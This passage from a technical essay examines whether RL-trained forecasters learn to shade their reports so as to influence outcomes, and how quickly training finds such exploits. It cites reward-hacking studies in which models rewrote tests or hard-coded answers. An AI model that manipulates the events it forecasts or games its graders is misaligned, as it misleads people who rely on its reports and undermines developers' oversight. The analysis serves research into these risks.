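(second-best reward − worst reward) / (2 × (best reward − second-best reward)).

Here that is 0.024/0.016 = 1.5, and the ratio starts at 1. The ratio rises with every update, because reporting 0.20 always does better than the average and reporting 0.60 never does. With exact updates at a step size of 2/5, the probability of reporting 0.20 falls from 1 per cent to about 0.96 per cent over some 3,500 updates. It returns to 1 per cent after about 8,000 updates and is still below 4 per cent after 27,000, but it passes one half at about 32,500. Without the option of reporting 0.60, the probability of reporting 0.20 would rise from the first update and pass one half after about 17,000.

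The theorem correctly predicts that the policy converges to the best report, but its bound on the time this takes is very pessimistic. With c at about 0.0096, it guarantees that the policy has closed half the gap between the honest and the best report only after about 14 million updates. Mei and colleagues' simulation also shows that convergence time depends heavily on the starting policy. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 came close to the best action within 100 updates. One that started with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 moved towards the second-best action and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it.

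Developers often add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the policy's outputs varied. Mei and colleagues proved that the bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, but it also changes the policy that training converges to. The policy approaches probabilities proportional to e^(r/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus. With τ = 0.01, the three-report forecaster ends up reporting 0.20 67 per cent of the time, 0.40 30 per cent of the time and 0.60 3 per cent of the time. In the linear example, the reward for influence is so small that even a modest bonus has a visible effect. In the threshold example, where the event's chance jumps from 0.30 to 0.95 once the report reaches 0.60, the same bonus would make no visible difference to a choice between reporting 0.30 and 0.95.

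### When rewards arrive after many steps

These rates are for one question scored on its own. If developers sum the reward over a series of questions, so that an early forecast can earn credit for making later events easier to predict, the theory becomes much gloomier. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem on which the softmax policy gradient needs at least

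(1/step size) × S^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

updates, up to a constant factor, to bring its average shortfall down to 0.07. Here S is the number of states, c is a constant, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The policy starts with equal probabilities, has exact gradients, may start in any state and never has more than three actions to choose from.

The problem is a chain of states where the right choice in one state becomes clear only after the policy has nearly settled its choices in other states. The number of updates each main state needs is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the number needed by the state two places before it. If the second state took 1,000 updates, the fourth would take at least about 32,000, the sixth 5.6 million and the eighth 13 billion. Li and colleagues prove this for γ above 0.96, where rewards dozens of steps away still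 matter. The result does not cover a forecaster scored question by question.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a related obstacle. In a chain of H steps, only one action out of four moves forward, and only the far end gives a reward. If the policy chooses the forward action with a probability below one quarter at every step, then in a long enough chain the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy is far from the best one. A forecaster would face the same obstacle if it had to shade a long run of forecasts in just the right way before it gained anything. Demski worries that training on total reward would credit Monday's shaded forecast with Tuesday's gain. Both results make this worry less pressing for long and intricate schemes than for a scheme that brings a gain on the next question.

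### Sampled outcomes and early commitment

Assuming exact gradients also obscures a difference between algorithms. The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that the logits of rare actions move as easily as those of common ones. With exact gradients, it adds the step size times r(p) to the logit of each report p. In the three-report case, it would make the report 0.20 as likely as 0.40 after about 1,400 updates at a step size of 2/5, while the plain gradient needs about 32,500. Researchers often interpret PPO and TRPO, two widely used training algorithms, as versions of the natural policy gradient.

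The ranking reverses when the algorithm learns from samples. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for rewards that are positive and free of noise. The plain softmax gradient still converges to the best action in probability, but the natural gradient can settle permanently on any action, including the worst. The sampled natural gradient adds r(p)/π(p) to the logit of the action p it drew and leaves the other logits unchanged, so each draw makes that action more likely to be drawn again.

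The three-report forecaster shows how severe this is. Adding 1 to every reward makes the rewards positive, at 0.768, 0.760 and 0.736. At a step size of 1, the first draw of 0.40 adds 0.78 to its logit, which more than halves the odds of drawing anything else. The chance that the policy reports 0.40 at every update from then on is about 96 per cent. If the policy draws 0.20 first, that one draw adds nearly 77 to the logit of 0.20 and makes that report practically certain. Drawing 0.60 first has almost the same effect for 0.60, the worst report.

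A baseline weakens this trap. With the policy's average reward subtracted, a draw of 0.40 adds only 0.00016. But live outcomes are noisy, so luck matters again. If the first draw is 0.20, that report's logit rises by 20 if the event does not happen and falls by 40 if it does. After that one outcome, the policy is almost certain either to report 0.20 or to avoid it.

Mei and colleagues showed in 2021 that this trade-off is general. An algorithm that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which action is best, can either reach the best action with probability 1, with its shortfall shrinking no faster than 1/t, or converge faster but with some unavoidable chance of failing. They use this to explain why practical methods depend so much on their random starting point, and recover a high chance of success by training an ensemble of policies.

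More recent work extends the convergence guarantee for the plain softmax gradient to noisy rewards in bandits, which are decision problems with one state, like a single repeated question. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that the algorithm converges to the best action at a constant step size, but the proof required a step size small enough for the problem at hand. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the algorithm converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size.

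The proof in *Small steps no more* depends on softmax updates shrinking as an action approaches certainty. When the policy draws an action that has probability π, that action's logit changes by the step size times (1 − π) times the reward. Even if the policy drew the same action every time, the probability of drawing something else would shrink no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the policy is certain to draw something else eventually, however many updates have passed. It therefore samples at least two actions infinitely often. With two actions, the better one's logit rises on average at every update, and in the long run this drift makes the policy converge to that action. The paper extends the argument to any finite number of actions.

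This theorem closely fits a forecaster that chooses from a fixed list of reports on one recurring question and receives a reward of −(p − y)² each time, because that is a bandit with bounded, noisy rewards. If the forecaster trains with plain softmax updates, it will end up reporting 0.20 for an event that has a 32 per cent chance once that report is made, even if it starts out almost perfectly honest. Of the results in this literature, this one comes closest to proving that trained forecasters behave as optimal-policy analysis predicts.

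Its main weakness is that it holds only in the long run, with no bound on how long that takes. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* calls this kind of exploration "weak" and leaves strong exploration, with the best possible speed in finite time, to future work. The theorem in *Small steps no more* also assumes that no two actions have exactly the same expected reward. That holds for reports of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, but a forecaster that reports in whole percentage points has the same expected reward for 0.19 and 0.21. The paper conjectures that the algorithm also works with ties.

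### When questions share parameters

In all these results, each question has its own row in a table of logits. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, and the limits on what it can express may cause training to get stuck where it wouldn't with a table.

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two places, left and right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per period, staying on the right carries none, and moving carries a penalty of 2. If future penalties are weighted heavily enough, the best policy is to go right and stay there. Suppose the policy is a single number, the probability of choosing "right" in either place. Setting this probability to 1 gives the best policy. But if it starts near zero, raising it slightly adds moving penalties without keeping the policy on the right for long. Gradient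 descent therefore lowers it to zero, and the policy stays on the left forever.

Bhandari and Russo prove that no such trap exists under two main conditions and some regularity conditions. First, the family of policies must be closed under improvement, meaning that improving any member by choosing the best action for one period and then following the old policy gives another member of the family. Second, that single-period problem must have no suboptimal stationary points.

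The single-period condition is the one that matters for a forecaster scored question by question. Suppose a forecaster's policy always samples reports in a narrow band around a central value, and training can only shift the centre. With the hill-shaped loss of f(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, a band that starts to the right of the peak moves towards 1 and never reaches the best report, 0. A softmax table over the same reports would eventually reach 0, because it can move probability from one end to the other without passing through the middle.

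Whether policy-gradient training reaches the best policy depends on how the policy's parameters can rank the actions, not on how accurately they can represent the rewards. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) studies bandit policies whose logits are weighted sums of given features. It proves that the natural gradient with exact rewards finds the best action if and only if the closest fit to the rewards that the features allow ranks that action first. The plain gradient finds it if the features can preserve the order of the rewards and also meet a condition the paper calls non-domination.

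In the three-report example, suppose the only feature is the report itself. The closest fit to the rewards of −0.232, −0.240 and −0.264 is −0.107, −0.215 and −0.322. The fitted values are far from the rewards but in the same order, so the natural gradient still finds the best report, 0.20. If the allowed reports were instead 0, 0.20 and 0.40, the best report would be the middle one, and a policy with only this feature could never make it the most likely.

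Guarantees for neural networks are weaker. When the policy class may not contain the best policy, Agarwal and colleagues prove only that the natural gradient does as well as the best policy in the class, up to error terms. One term is the error in approximating the values of actions, multiplied by the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there. If the best policy relies on states where training rarely starts, the bound guarantees almost nothing.

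Other proofs cover special kinds of neural network. Bhandari and Russo mention a 2019 result by Wang and colleagues for two-layer networks with far more parameters than they need. Such networks behave almost like weighted sums of fixed features, whereas the networks behind today's language models learn new features as they train. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) covers neural policies for several learners that cooperate over a communication network. Its proof assumes that the situations and actions seen during training stay close to those the policy would produce in the long run.

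### Which assumptions a real forecaster meets

The table sets the main assumptions against a large network trained on real events.

| Assumption | A forecaster that meets it | A large network scored on real events |
|---|---|---|
| A separate logit for every question and report | A table with one row per question | Fails: one set of parameters serves all questions |
| Exact gradients, or samples of a kind the theorems cover | One recurring question with plain softmax updates | Fails in part: each question resolves once, and developers often use other algorithms |
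| Starting states that cover the space | Training includes every question | Fails: questions that a forecast could sway may be rare or absent |
| Fixed expected rewards | A response function that never changes | Doubtful: people's trust in a forecaster changes with its record |
| A clear gap between the best report and the rest | Reports of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 | Weak: in whole percentage points, 0.20 beats 0.21 by only 0.00002 |
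| Unlimited updates | A limit in a theorem | Fails |

Agarwal and colleagues left open whether coverage was necessary. Mei and colleagues showed in 2020 that it was, using a counterexample made of separate one-step problems, much like a list of unrelated forecasting questions. If training never starts in one of these problems, the gradient for its logits is zero and its policy never changes. A table that had never trained on bank runs would therefore keep its initial forecasts about them. A network might not, because its shared parameters could carry over a habit of either influential or honest reporting from other questions, and none of these theorems determines which.

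If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but training may still succeed. Reinforcement learning works well on many problems where no theorem applies. The theorems show that a small learner reaches the manipulative optimum if it trains for long enough and its training covers the states well. Whether a large network also reaches it has to be tested by experiment.

### What a partly trained policy does

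Real training always stops before the limit. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, studied policies that had pursued a reward only part of the way. The researchers gave each simulated environment a true reward and a proxy reward. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The environments were small grids, trees and random problems, which they solved without neural networks, using value iteration, which computes values directly from a known model of the environment.

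Their explanation is geometric and carries over to the three-report forecaster. The proxy is the Brier score, and the true aim is a small squared gap between the report and the event's chance. The squared gap is 0.0144 for reports of 0.20 and 0.60, and zero for 0.40. A policy that starts with equal probabilities has an average squared gap of 0.0096. The steepest way to improve the score is to move probability from 0.60 to the other two reports, which also makes the forecaster more accurate. When the probability of 0.60 reaches zero, the policy reports 0.20 with probability 4/7 and 0.40 with probability 3/7, and the average squared gap has fallen to 0.0082. From then on, the only way to improve the score is to move probability from 0.40 to 0.20, which raises the average squared gap to 0.0144. The score improves throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice that accuracy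 had started to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping training when the proxy's improvement per unit of change in the policy drops below a threshold. In the three-report case, that improvement falls to about a quarter of its earlier value at the turn, and their rule stops training exactly there. The rule requires an upper bound on how far the proxy departs from the true reward. For a forecaster, that bound depends on the response function, which the developer usually doesn't know. In their experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward but lost 10 to 44 per cent of that reward on average, depending on the environment.

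The nearly honest policy that started at 98 per cent goes through the same two phases more slowly. Its average squared gap shrinks for about 9,000 updates while the forecaster stops reporting 0.60, and later becomes almost 70 times as large. If training stopped at any point in the first 27,000 updates, the forecaster would still report 0.40 at least about 96 per cent of the time.

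## Whether training ever tries the influential forecast

The nearly honest policy in the three-report example already reported 0.20 one time in a hundred, so its updates could strengthen that report. A real forecaster may never have made the influential report. Turner argues that a learner isn't drawn to rewards it has never obtained, and the convergence theorems guarantee only that plain softmax updates eventually sample every allowed report. How soon a forecaster discovers its influence depends on how widely the policy samples and how many outcomes it takes to distinguish a better report from a lucky one.

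### Telling a small gain from luck

In the linear example, where a report of p gives the event a chance of 0.24 + 0.4p, a report of 0.20 has an expected loss of 0.232 and a report of 0.40 has one of 0.240. Single losses vary far more than that. After a report of 0.20 the loss is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. After a report of 0.40 it is 0.36 or 0.16. The variance of a loss with two possible values is the squared gap between them, times the chance of one, times the chance of the other:

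- for 0.20: 0.60² × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.0783
- for 0.40: 0.20² × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.0096

With n resolved forecasts at each report, the standard error of the difference between the two average losses is √(0.0879/n). The gain of 0.008 equals two standard errors when n = 4 × 0.0879/0.008², or about 5,500 forecasts at each report and 11,000 in all. Even then, the honest report would have the lower average loss by chance about one time in 44. Training doesn't run a significance test, but the same noise enters its updates, and over far fewer outcomes it changes the policy more than the gain does.

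Real questions supply outcomes slowly, even in *FutureWorld*, which is about as fast as live training gets. Each evening the system issues 500 questions that should resolve the next day, then looks up the answers 24 hours later. Over five days of observation, it could not find about 36 per cent of the answers in time, and it discards those questions. That leaves some 320 outcomes a day, so collecting 11,000 would take 34 days if every question reacted to the forecast as in the linear example, and over nine years if only one in a hundred did. The published experiment trained for eight days. Questions about elections or wars take months to resolve, so developers often train on past events and hide later information from the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Future-as-Label*, where rewards from realised outcomes improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by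 27 per cent. Because such outcomes are fixed before the model makes its forecasts, it cannot discover any influence by training on them.

### Reaching a distant threshold

The threshold example has the opposite difficulty. Moving the report from 0.30 to 0.95 brings a large gain, but the report has no effect until it reaches 0.60. Suppose the policy draws its reports from a Gaussian centred on 0.30. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is six standard deviations away, and the policy crosses it about once in a billion samples. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold is three away, and the policy crosses it about once in 740 samples. A forecaster that published 500 such forecasts a day would cross the threshold about once every 5,500 years in the first case and once every day and a half in the second.

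Crossing now and then may not be enough. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a classifier whose training adds Gaussian noise to the network's raw outputs and rewards the result with a strictly proper score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that the average update then follows the slope of the score smoothed by the noise. The same holds for a Gaussian forecaster whose centre training can move, so one can work out where the centre goes from 0.30 (ignoring the fact that reports stop at 0 and 1):

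| Spread | Samples at 0.60 or above | Where average updates take the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in a billion | stays at 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 740 | stops at about 0.304 |
| 0.15 | 1 in 44 | climbs to about 0.95 |

At a spread of 0.10, the rare successes pull the centre up a little, but the thousands of ordinary samples, for which 0.30 is a more accurate forecast, pull it back. The centre would have to pass about 0.47 before the average update moved it the rest of the way to the influential forecast. Noisy updates, each computed from a few outcomes, could take it past that point by luck. If training can also adjust the spread, it reduces the spread, because on an ordinary question a spread of σ adds σ² to the expected loss. Training on ordinary questions therefore makes the forecaster less likely to try the influential forecast by chance.

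But a language model's reports needn't follow a bell curve. The model writes some reasoning and then a number, so the chance that it reports 95 per cent depends on how often it samples an argument for 95 per cent. That chance can be much higher or lower than a bell curve centred on 30 per cent would give.

### Devices that widen sampling

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in language-model training comes mainly from the randomness of sampling each token (a word or piece of a word), adjusted by temperature and entropy bonuses. That randomness tends to run out. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that reinforcing successful attempts concentrates the policy on them, so it tries fewer other things, finds fewer new successes, and concentrates further. Researchers call the end state entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning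 for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with worse collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well.

An entropy bonus would keep the Gaussian forecaster's spread from shrinking to zero. With a bonus of weight τ, the spread settles at σ = √(τ/2), where the bonus balances the loss from the spread. A weight of 0.01 holds the spread at 0.07, and about one sample in 90,000 then crosses the threshold. A weight of 0.04 holds it at 0.14, just wide enough for the centre to climb to 0.95, but this spread adds 0.02 to the expected loss on every ordinary question.

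In a language model, the entropy bonus usually applies to tokens, which is poorly suited to making a forecaster try different forecasts. The forecaster might phrase its reasoning in many ways and still report 30 per cent each time. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games presented as text. A bonus weight of 0.01 left the models stuck in the same strategies, and a weight of 0.1 made their output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that varying single tokens doesn't make a model commit to a different course of action and sustain it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar dilemma, with collapse when there is no bonus and instability when training maximises entropy directly.

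**Temperature** divides the logits by a number T before sampling, so a T above 1 makes unlikely outputs more likely. For the Gaussian forecaster, this multiplies the spread by √T. Starting from a spread of 0.05, a temperature of 2 gives one crossing in 90,000 samples and a temperature of 4 gives one in 740. However, a language model sampled at a temperature of 4 would write mostly nonsense. The effect of a moderate increase doesn't last. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

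**Drawing many samples per question** makes a rare output more likely to turn up. If one sample in 740 is a crossing, the chance of getting at least one is 8 per cent with 64 samples and 2 per cent with 16. But only one forecast per question is published, and it gets one outcome, so the other samples provide no evidence of what would have happened if they had been published.

Scoring all the samples on that one outcome can remove the incentive. *FutureWorld* trains with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It samples four answers per question and scores them all on the same event. Suppose a version of this system published one of the four at random. If that report made the event less likely, all four rewards would rise by about the same amount, and subtracting the group's average would cancel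 the gain. In the linear example, if reports are spread evenly around a centre p, the average update is proportional to f(p) − p. The policy therefore settles at the honest 0.40, even though the published report came from the policy itself.

In the threshold example, if three samples are 0.30, one is 0.95, and one of the four is published at random, the published forecast is probably 0.30. All four samples are scored on the resulting outcome, so the 0.95 report has an average loss of 0.49, against 0.28 for the others, and training discourages it. If it were scored only when it was published, its average loss would be 0.0475. With many samples per question, the influential report has the lower average loss only if the policy already makes it more than half the time. If a developer instead published and scored a single sample per question, and compared its reward with a baseline from other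 questions, the update would include the forecast's effect on the outcome.

The usual form of GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the four reports are nearly equal, each outcome then pushes the report equally hard, whatever its current value, so reports can drift towards 0 or 1, depending on which outcome is more common. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasters trained on outcomes may end up predicting close to 0 or 100 per cent, although it treats this as a sign that the model isn't searching and reasoning properly. Extreme reports are a kind of exploration, but this drift would take the threshold forecaster from 0.30 towards zero, away from the range where its reports have influence.

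**Curiosity rewards** directly reward novelty. *Self-Questioning Language Models* lists several kinds, including rewards for reaching states that the agent's own model predicts badly. Those would discourage manipulation, because a forecaster gains from influence by making events easier to predict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a bonus for rarely given final answers. This would do more to help a forecaster discover its influence, since its final answer is the probability it reports, but the bonus would have to be large. If an event has a 30 per cent chance and doesn't react to the forecast, reporting 0.95 instead of 0.3 raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.63, so a bonus below 0.42 would not offset the increase. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) instead selects responses that differ from earlier ones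 in the model's internal representations. For most pairs of model and task, this method found a correct answer in fewer samples than random sampling did.

### What training finds that the starting model almost never does

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models anything they could not already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. Trained models did better on one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Training made right answers more frequent but narrowed the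 range of problems the model could solve at all.

A smaller study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), supports this. It sampled an untrained model 64 times on each of 29 school mathematics problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every problem at least once, and on average about 24 per cent of its attempts were correct. If forecasting is similar, training will strengthen influential forecasts that the starting model makes once in four or once in 64 samples, but there is less reason to expect it to find one that the model makes once in a billion.

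When the starting model never succeeds, ordinary training stalls. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. It never did, so every reward was zero and so was the gradient. Methods meant to improve credit assignment, reward intermediate steps or encourage diverse answers also failed, two of them even after about five times as much training. The model did learn the task when easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, were mixed into its training. Two other sets of easier graphs didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that solved only those graphs. With two-branch graphs, for instance, it often checked two branches and stopped.

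Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame a similar problem with partial credit. Their 4-billion-parameter model had to write programs in an invented language, and on one family of problems it never succeeded in 128 attempts. Training with a pass-or-fail reward failed. The researchers then began by rewarding the share of tests each program passed, before switching back to pass-or-fail. The model still solved under 1 per cent of problems for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. So training can find behaviour that the starting model practically never shows, if the reward gives credit for partial progress.

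The Brier score already gives a forecaster partial credit. In the linear example, this encourages it to move towards the influential report, since every small step from 0.40 down to 0.20 lowers the expected loss, but in the threshold example it discourages such moves, because the loss rises until the report reaches 0.60. Easier questions could have the same effect here as they did for Prakash and Buvanesh. If some events reacted to any report above 0.40, a forecaster whose reports centred on 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10 would exceed that threshold in 16 per cent of its samples, and a habit of inflating forecasts might then carry over to events with higher thresholds.

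Hard problems are an imperfect comparison for influential forecasts. In *LLMZero* (2026), nine chemistry subtasks stayed at zero under every training schedule because the model could not write valid molecular formulas. Any forecaster can write "95 per cent", but it may have no reason to do so.

### How a rare exploit spreads

Once a policy has sampled an exploit and earned a reward for it, the exploit can take over quickly. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs, with about 19 million sampled answers, on programming problems whose graders had deliberate loopholes. In one version, a model could pass by writing its own test function. The paper defines takeover as the step at which at least half of a model's answers used the loophole. A higher rate of loophole use before training did not always mean an earlier takeover, and repeated runs with the same settings differed.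 Drawing more samples per problem could make takeover happen earlier, as expected if the exploit is rare at first and must be sampled before training can reinforce it. In another version, clear cases of hard-coding the expected answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests, yet hard-coding eventually dominated.

In those runs, the exploit raised a failing answer's reward from at most 0.5 to as much as 3.5, and each answer was graded separately and immediately. An influential forecast in the threshold example would also gain a clear advantage if the forecaster published it, though feedback would come one outcome at a time. These experiments give no evidence that the linear example's much smaller gain would spread at a similar speed.

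*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on whether the starting model ever tries the exploit. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. About 1.2 per cent of these examples happened to cheat. Cheating rates still started near zero, but in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters they rose within 100 steps and peaked between 80 and 90 per cent. Another 8-billion-parameter model never learned to cheat. With the number of examples held at 2,000, cheating rose earlier when a larger share of the examples cheated.

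The timing was similar in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), where the rate of cheating passed 25 per cent near step 164 and levelled off near 65 per cent. A system with a memory may learn to cheat without any training updates. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word games in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often took several games to find it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A forecasting agent that keeps notes on its past forecasts could settle on an influential style of reporting in the same way.

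The tendency to repeat whatever worked first can also keep a forecaster honest. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, a boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles and is supposed to complete laps. The models immediately found that they could step back and forth over one arrow, and they settled on this strategy during training, scoring about 22 points. Completing laps would have earned up to about 50, but they never sampled a full lap. In another of the games, telling the models to explore only delayed their settling on an unsafe shortcut. The first rewarded strategy in these games was the exploit, whereas a forecaster trained on ordinary questions starts with the honest report, which scores well almost everywhere. By the same mechanism, it could keep giving honest reports and never try an influential report that would score better.

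### Knowledge in place of trial

The calculations so far assume that a policy reaches the influential forecast only by chance. But a pretrained language model has been trained on text about forecasts that affect outcomes. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) traces the literature from Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, in which depositors may all withdraw because each expects the others to, to studies of how Twitter posts contributed to the run on Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Perdomo mentions election predictions that change turnout and economic forecasts that move prices. From such texts, a model could reason that backers will join a venture once a trusted forecast is high enough, and report 95 per cent without ever having tried 60. If one attempt in a hundred contained this reasoning, the forecaster would make the influential report about ten million times as often as the Gaussian policy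 with a spread of 0.05. Such reasoning would also provide a mechanism for the route through generalisation that Hudson lists, since it needs no influential report during training.

Researchers already use language to get models to try things they would rarely try by chance. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a method in which the model explores by reasoning out strategies in words, aimed at problems where the starting model almost never succeeds. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a vision-language model looks at where a robot's policy fails and rewrites its instructions, which got learning started on tasks with no initial success. People who study exploits also use prompts this way to save time. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and its system prompt gives the model hints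 about the available cheats. Telling a forecaster in its prompt that its number will appear on the front page of a newspaper could work as a similar hint.

General knowledge does not guarantee that a forecaster will try the influential forecast, however. The models in *Countdown-Code* had presumably all read about cheating on tests, but six of the eight still didn't learn to do it. Their training also affected which exploit they used. A model that had cheating examples in its training data almost always rewrote the test, as those examples sometimes did, whereas one that found cheating by reinforcement learning alone changed the target. A forecaster that has read about bank runs may therefore try forecasts that influence banks but not forecasts that influence the price of onions.

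Knowing that forecasts affect outcomes doesn't reveal the response function. A forecaster that guesses the threshold is at 0.55 and reports 0.55 raises its expected loss from 0.21 to about 0.27 and learns only that its guess was wrong. In the linear example, a model that knew f could calculate the best report without experimenting, but training would still have to reward that calculation through the same noisy outcomes. Knowledge helps here by pooling evidence across questions. A policy that learns each question separately needs thousands of outcomes for each, while a general habit of shading forecasts is reinforced by small gains across every question whose forecast has an audience.

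Before training a model, a developer could estimate how often it proposes influencing the outcome by sampling many answers to questions that people would act on and reading the reasoning. Finding no cases in 1,000 samples would rule out only rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a training run of about 59,000 answers, the average in Deng and colleagues' data, would contain nearly 180 cases.

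## Gradients that pass through simulators and learned world models

A pathwise gradient can push a forecaster toward an influential report it has never made, whereas a policy gradient can reinforce such a report only after the forecaster makes it. To compute a pathwise gradient, the developer supplies a model of how reports change outcomes, and the update differentiates through that model, linking the network's parameters to the report, the event's probability and the loss. Robotics researchers similarly differentiate through physics simulators whose code also computes derivatives. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo and DiffTaichi as examples.

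In the linear example, where f(p) = 0.24 + 0.4p, a developer who knows the formula can compute the influence part of the slope without publishing any forecasts. At the honest report of 0.40, the influence part is 0.08 and the accuracy part is zero, so an update with a step size of 0.01 lowers the report to 0.3992. Each update closes 0.4 per cent of the remaining gap to 0.20, so the report covers half the distance in about 170 updates.

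### How the code treats the event

An event either happens or doesn't, which makes its outcome awkward to differentiate. A simulator normally draws a random number between 0 and 1 and lets the event happen if the number is below f(p), the event's probability given report p. A pathwise gradient holds that number fixed and measures how the loss changes as the report moves. If the report is 0.40 and the number is 0.70, the event doesn't happen, and a slightly different report wouldn't change that. Small changes in the report leave the outcome unchanged for almost every draw, so the influence part of the gradient disappears and training settles at 0.40, even though the simulator models readers' reactions perfectly.

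The developer can avoid this by averaging the loss over both outcomes, weighted by the model's chances, and differentiating the average. The developer can also use a straight-through gradient, which draws the event but computes the derivative as if the draw were the chance. The result with the Brier score then depends on how the developer writes the formula. (p − y)² and y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p² are equal whenever the outcome y is 0 or 1, but they have different slopes in y. The slope of the first averages 2(f(p) − p), which is zero at a fixed point. The slope of the second is 1 − 2p, which gives the correct influence part.

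| How the code treats the event | Influence part at 0.40 | Where the report settles |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the event, holding the random number fixed | 0 | 0.40 |
| Straight-through, loss written as (p − y)² | 0 | 0.40 |
| Straight-through, loss written as y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p² | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Averages the loss over both outcomes | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The usual logarithmic score is already a weighted sum of the two penalties, so straight-through training under it includes the influence part. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, argues that comparing whole software packages obscures such differences. It separates what a derivative refers to from how a program computes it.

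### When the model has the wrong slope

Developers rarely know f and have to learn it from past forecasts. If every past report was 0.40, the record shows only how often the event happened after a report of 0.40. A model fitted to that record may predict 40 per cent whatever the report, in which case its slope is zero and training stays at the fixed point.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps refitting the model so that it always gives the right chance at the current report, but the model's slope is s while the true slope is 0.4. Training then settles where 2(p − f(p)) + (1 − 2p)s = 0.

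| Slope in the model | Where the report settles | True chance after it | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.425 | 0.41 | 0.242 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.237 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.232 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |

The settling point is very sensitive to the slope. Overestimating the slope by a fifth leads the forecaster to give the event a probability of zero, and it then scores no better than the honest forecaster.

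To learn how much reports affect outcomes, a developer also needs past reports that varied for reasons unrelated to the event, for instance because the system added a small random number before publishing. An honest forecaster assigns 20 per cent to unlikely events and 80 per cent to likely ones, and these events happen 20 and 80 per cent of the time. A model that predicts outcomes from these reports alone will find a slope of 1 whether or not anyone reads the forecasts. In the linear example, training with a slope of 1 would drive the report from 0.40 to zero.

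Given such variation, a report's influence on the event is easier to detect than the resulting difference in score. In the linear example, detecting the eight-point difference in the event's frequency at two standard errors takes about 290 outcomes after reports of 0.20 and 290 after reports of 0.40, while detecting the difference in score takes 5,500 of each. If the slope were 0.04, the frequency comparison would take about 30,000 of each and the score comparison more than 200 million. Modest influence therefore gives less protection against manipulation when a developer models the influence than when training only compares scores. But 290 outcomes at each report leave the slope uncertain by 0.2 either way. Narrowing that to 0.04 takes about 7,000 at each report, and the table shows how much the report changes even within that range.

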